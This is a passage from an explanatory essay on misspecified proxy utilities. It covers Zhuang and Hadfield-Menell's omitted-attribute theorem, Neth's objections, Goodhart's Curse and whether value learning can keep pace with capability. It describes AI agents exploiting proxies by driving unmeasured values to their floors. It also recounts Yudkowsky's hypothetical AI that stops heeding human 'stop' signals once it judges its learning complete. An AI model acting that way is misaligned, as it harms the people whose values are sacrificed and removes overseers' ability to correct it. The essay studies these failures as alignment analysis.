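A proxy of 0.99a leaves out b entirely. Its value for any future is between 0 and 0.01 below the true utility, so the span of its error is 0.01 and the agent loses at most 0.01.

If b can fall as low as −1,000, an agent that ends up with a = 1 and b = −1,000 gets a true utility of −9.01 instead of 1. The weight on b is still only 0.01, but that is the change in utility per unit of b, and b can now change by a thousand units.

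The loss can also be severe when both features stay between 0 and 1, if they multiply instead of adding:

U = a × b.

Suppose the agent has one unit of resources to divide between a and b. The best plan is to give half to each, which is worth 0.25. An agent that maximises a alone puts everything into a and gets 0. With the additive formula, putting everything into a would have been optimal.

In Yudkowsky's examples, the features of value combine more like a product than a sum. A million discoveries may be worth very little if nobody is there to enjoy them. One reader of his essay objected that "fragile" was the wrong word, and compared value to a tower that suffers more from losing one of four large beams than one of 25 small ones. That is true if the features add up, because leaving out one of 25 equally weighted features then removes at most 4% of the total value, but if they multiply,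 leaving one out can remove all of it.

Leaving a feature out of a product does little harm, though, if that feature can't vary much. If the agent can't push b below 0.9, it loses at most 0.1 in utility when b is left out of a × b.

If the proxy treats the missing feature as fixed at its present level, its error on an option is the change in true utility from resetting that feature to its present level and leaving everything else the same. So ε is the largest such change among the options available to the agent. It depends on how the feature combines with the others and how much the agent can change it.

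### Why can limited resources make an omission so costly?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose proxy leaves out some of the things people care about. The world has L attributes, and people want more of each. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L. Resources are limited, so once the robot has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

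If the robot keeps improving its proxy until the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. The table follows one path the system could take, on which revenue always equals quality and diversity always equals well-being.

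| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system does a lot of good at first. But the last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86. The final regret is 5.86, so no rescaling of the proxy could bring ε below 2.93.

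Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited losses. It assumes that, for any level of utility, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or leaves utility below that level. (Mathematically, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set for every u, if we ignore the floors.) The robot then drives true utility down to any chosen level or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

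Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows how this happens. The agent that maximised happiness alone stopped at a happiness of about 4.25, where beauty reached its floor of 0. If the floor were −1,000, the agent would give up 1,000 units of beauty to raise happiness by about 0.07, to about 4.32, and true utility would be about −996.

True utility is a sum here, so adding values together doesn't protect us if one of them can fall very far.

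### Which assumption conflicts with the uniform bound?

The disastrous result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) depends on utility being able to fall arbitrarily low. A reviewer's summary on the paper's NeurIPS review page is, roughly, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some area of the space is arbitrarily bad. When the proxy is within ε of the true utility, regret is at most 2ε, so regret can be unlimited only if the proxy's error is too.

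Limited resources and a missing attribute aren't enough on their own to make the loss disastrous. Suppose again that U is 0.99a + 0.01b, where neither a nor b can be negative and a² + b² can't exceed 1. An agent that maximises a pushes b to its minimum of 0, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict. It reaches a utility of 0.99, and the highest possible is about 0.99005, so it loses about 0.00005.

Neth has two objections to the theorem. In practice, features such as beauty may not be able to fall far enough for it to apply. Its main assumption also excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, even though proxies can fail for those functions too. He illustrates the second objection by converting the utility of happiness (x) and beauty (y) to a scale between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))). Maximising happiness alone is still a mistake on this scale, and it loses about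 0.013 if beauty can't fall below 0 and almost 1 if beauty can fall to −1,000. A lower limit on utility therefore caps the regret, but it doesn't make ε small.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. This condition covers many more cases, but it doesn't determine how much worse things get. If the agent in the example with a² + b² starts from the best state, Actual Balance holds and the eventual loss is only 0.00005.

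A more basic objection is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the conflict they set out to study. If people want more of every attribute and every attribute uses up resources, there will always be trade-offs that a proxy can get wrong, but some good things don't compete for resources.

A proxy can be far from the true utility in extreme outcomes and still err in a harmless direction. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum discussion, gives the example of a total utilitarian who follows the proxy "do the best for the worst off". If we scale this proxy to match true utility in ordinary circumstances, extreme outcomes can be better than it predicts. Expecting them to be worse means assuming something about the form of human values.

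### Can we repair the proxy along the way?

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to prevent the robot from changing the omitted attributes at all. A proxy that treats those attributes as constant then matches the true utility on every remaining option, so ε is 0. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange, because the list of attributes that must stay unchanged is long and largely unknown.

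The alternative is for people to keep changing the proxy. At the start of the path in the table, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much true utility when spent on revenue as when spent on diversity. The two add the same utility once every attribute is at 5, and after that diversity adds more. Someone who noticed this could change the proxy in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot will approach the best state if the proxy always covers the attributes where extra resources add the most and the least utility, and everything else stays fixed. The proof assumes smooth functions and diminishing returns.

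Neth objects that we would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, but we use a proxy because we can't do that. He prefers the less demanding rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This rule doesn't guarantee a good result, since things could get worse immediately, and it requires an AI that lets people switch it off.

### Does the tolerable error shrink as agents become more capable?

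The robot in this model can vary each attribute separately, as long as it has the resources. In practice, many things we value rise and fall together. It is hard to make a town healthier, safer and richer without also making its people happier, so a proxy that leaves out happiness may work well for a long time. But a more capable agent might find ways to increase health, safety and wealth while happiness falls.

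To see how this affects the tolerable error, let

U = (1 − w)a + wb,

where w is the weight of the feature that the proxy leaves out. Let a be between 0 and 1, and let b lie anywhere from a − c to a. The number c measures how far the agent can pull the two features apart. An agent that maximises a alone loses up to w × c, so a loss of at most 0.01 requires w to be at most 0.01/c.

| How far the agent can separate a and b (c) | Largest tolerable weight on the missing feature (w) |
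|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% |

A weak agent can ignore half of what matters, while a very strong one can ignore at most a ten-thousandth. The uniform error is 0.01 in every row, so the tolerable ε is the same throughout. But a mistake in the weights that is harmless today may produce a much larger ε once the agent can reach more options.

*Goodhart's Curse* makes the same prediction, since a more powerful AI searches a larger space and can find smaller loopholes. It compares the problem to building a rocket, where enormous pressures break things that would hold in ordinary engineering. One response is to limit how hard the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists works that discuss this, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper and work on quantilizers and early stopping.

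### Could a more capable agent also learn better values?

An AI that gets better at finding unusual options may also get better at learning what people want. The outcome then depends on which ability improves faster. Suppose c doubles every year. If w halves every year, the possible loss stays the same. If w falls by only 30% a year, the possible loss grows by 40% a year and is about 29 times larger after ten years.

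Some evidence weighs against the worry that slightly wrong values are disastrous. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models were better proxies, and a larger language model didn't exploit its proxy more than a smaller one did. But the researchers compared only two sizes of language model.

Yudkowsky's answer is that learning can remove only part of the error. Let T be the target that designers define for the AI to learn, such as "whatever this procedure would infer from human brains". The error then has two parts:

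U' − U = (U' − T) + (T − U).

More evidence brings U' closer to T, but it doesn't reduce the difference between T and U, which comes from how the designers defined T. If U' is within 0.001 of T everywhere but T differs from U by up to 0.5, ε can still be about 0.5.

In his example, a young AI is unsure what human brains want, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and concludes that, by its definition, people want heroin most of all, so it has nothing more to learn from their protests. Its earlier uncertainty made it cautious in the cases where its definition was wrong, and learning removed that caution.

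This shows that better learning isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that T will usually be far from U. Yudkowsky granted in *Goodhart's Curse* that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. The later results on heavy-tailed errors give some conditions, but only for particular statistical models.

### What would each side need to show?

Someone who expects disaster has to show that the agent can reach, and would prefer, an option whose true utility is far below that of the best alternative. A list of values that the AI might lack doesn't show this. Nor does a large error in the utility assigned to some other option, because the agent may never choose it. They also have to explain why learning or human intervention wouldn't correct the error first.

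How intensely the agent optimises also matters. Carlsmith notes that an AI might get 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources, which would leave it much less to gain from controlling everything else. He also thinks similar values often lead to similar behaviour when agents pursue them mildly. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty might act much like an honest one in ordinary work.

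The optimist must show either that the error is capped on options nobody has examined, or that the agent will stay among options where a cap already holds. If the cap depends on learning, the optimist must also show that the AI is learning the right target and that its values improve at least as fast as its range of options grows. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence for this, because a weaker agent may have been unable to separate the things we value.

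Neither side can get its conclusion by counting possibilities, because the number of ways something can happen doesn't determine how likely it is. This undercuts one reply to the idea of a race between learning and capability, which was that optimists have the burden of proof because the race can go wrong in more ways than it can go right. A bridge can fall down in many more ways than it can stand, but most bridges stand because engineers know the loads and test the materials. For an AI's values, we would need comparable knowledge of how the errors grow as the AI gains new options.
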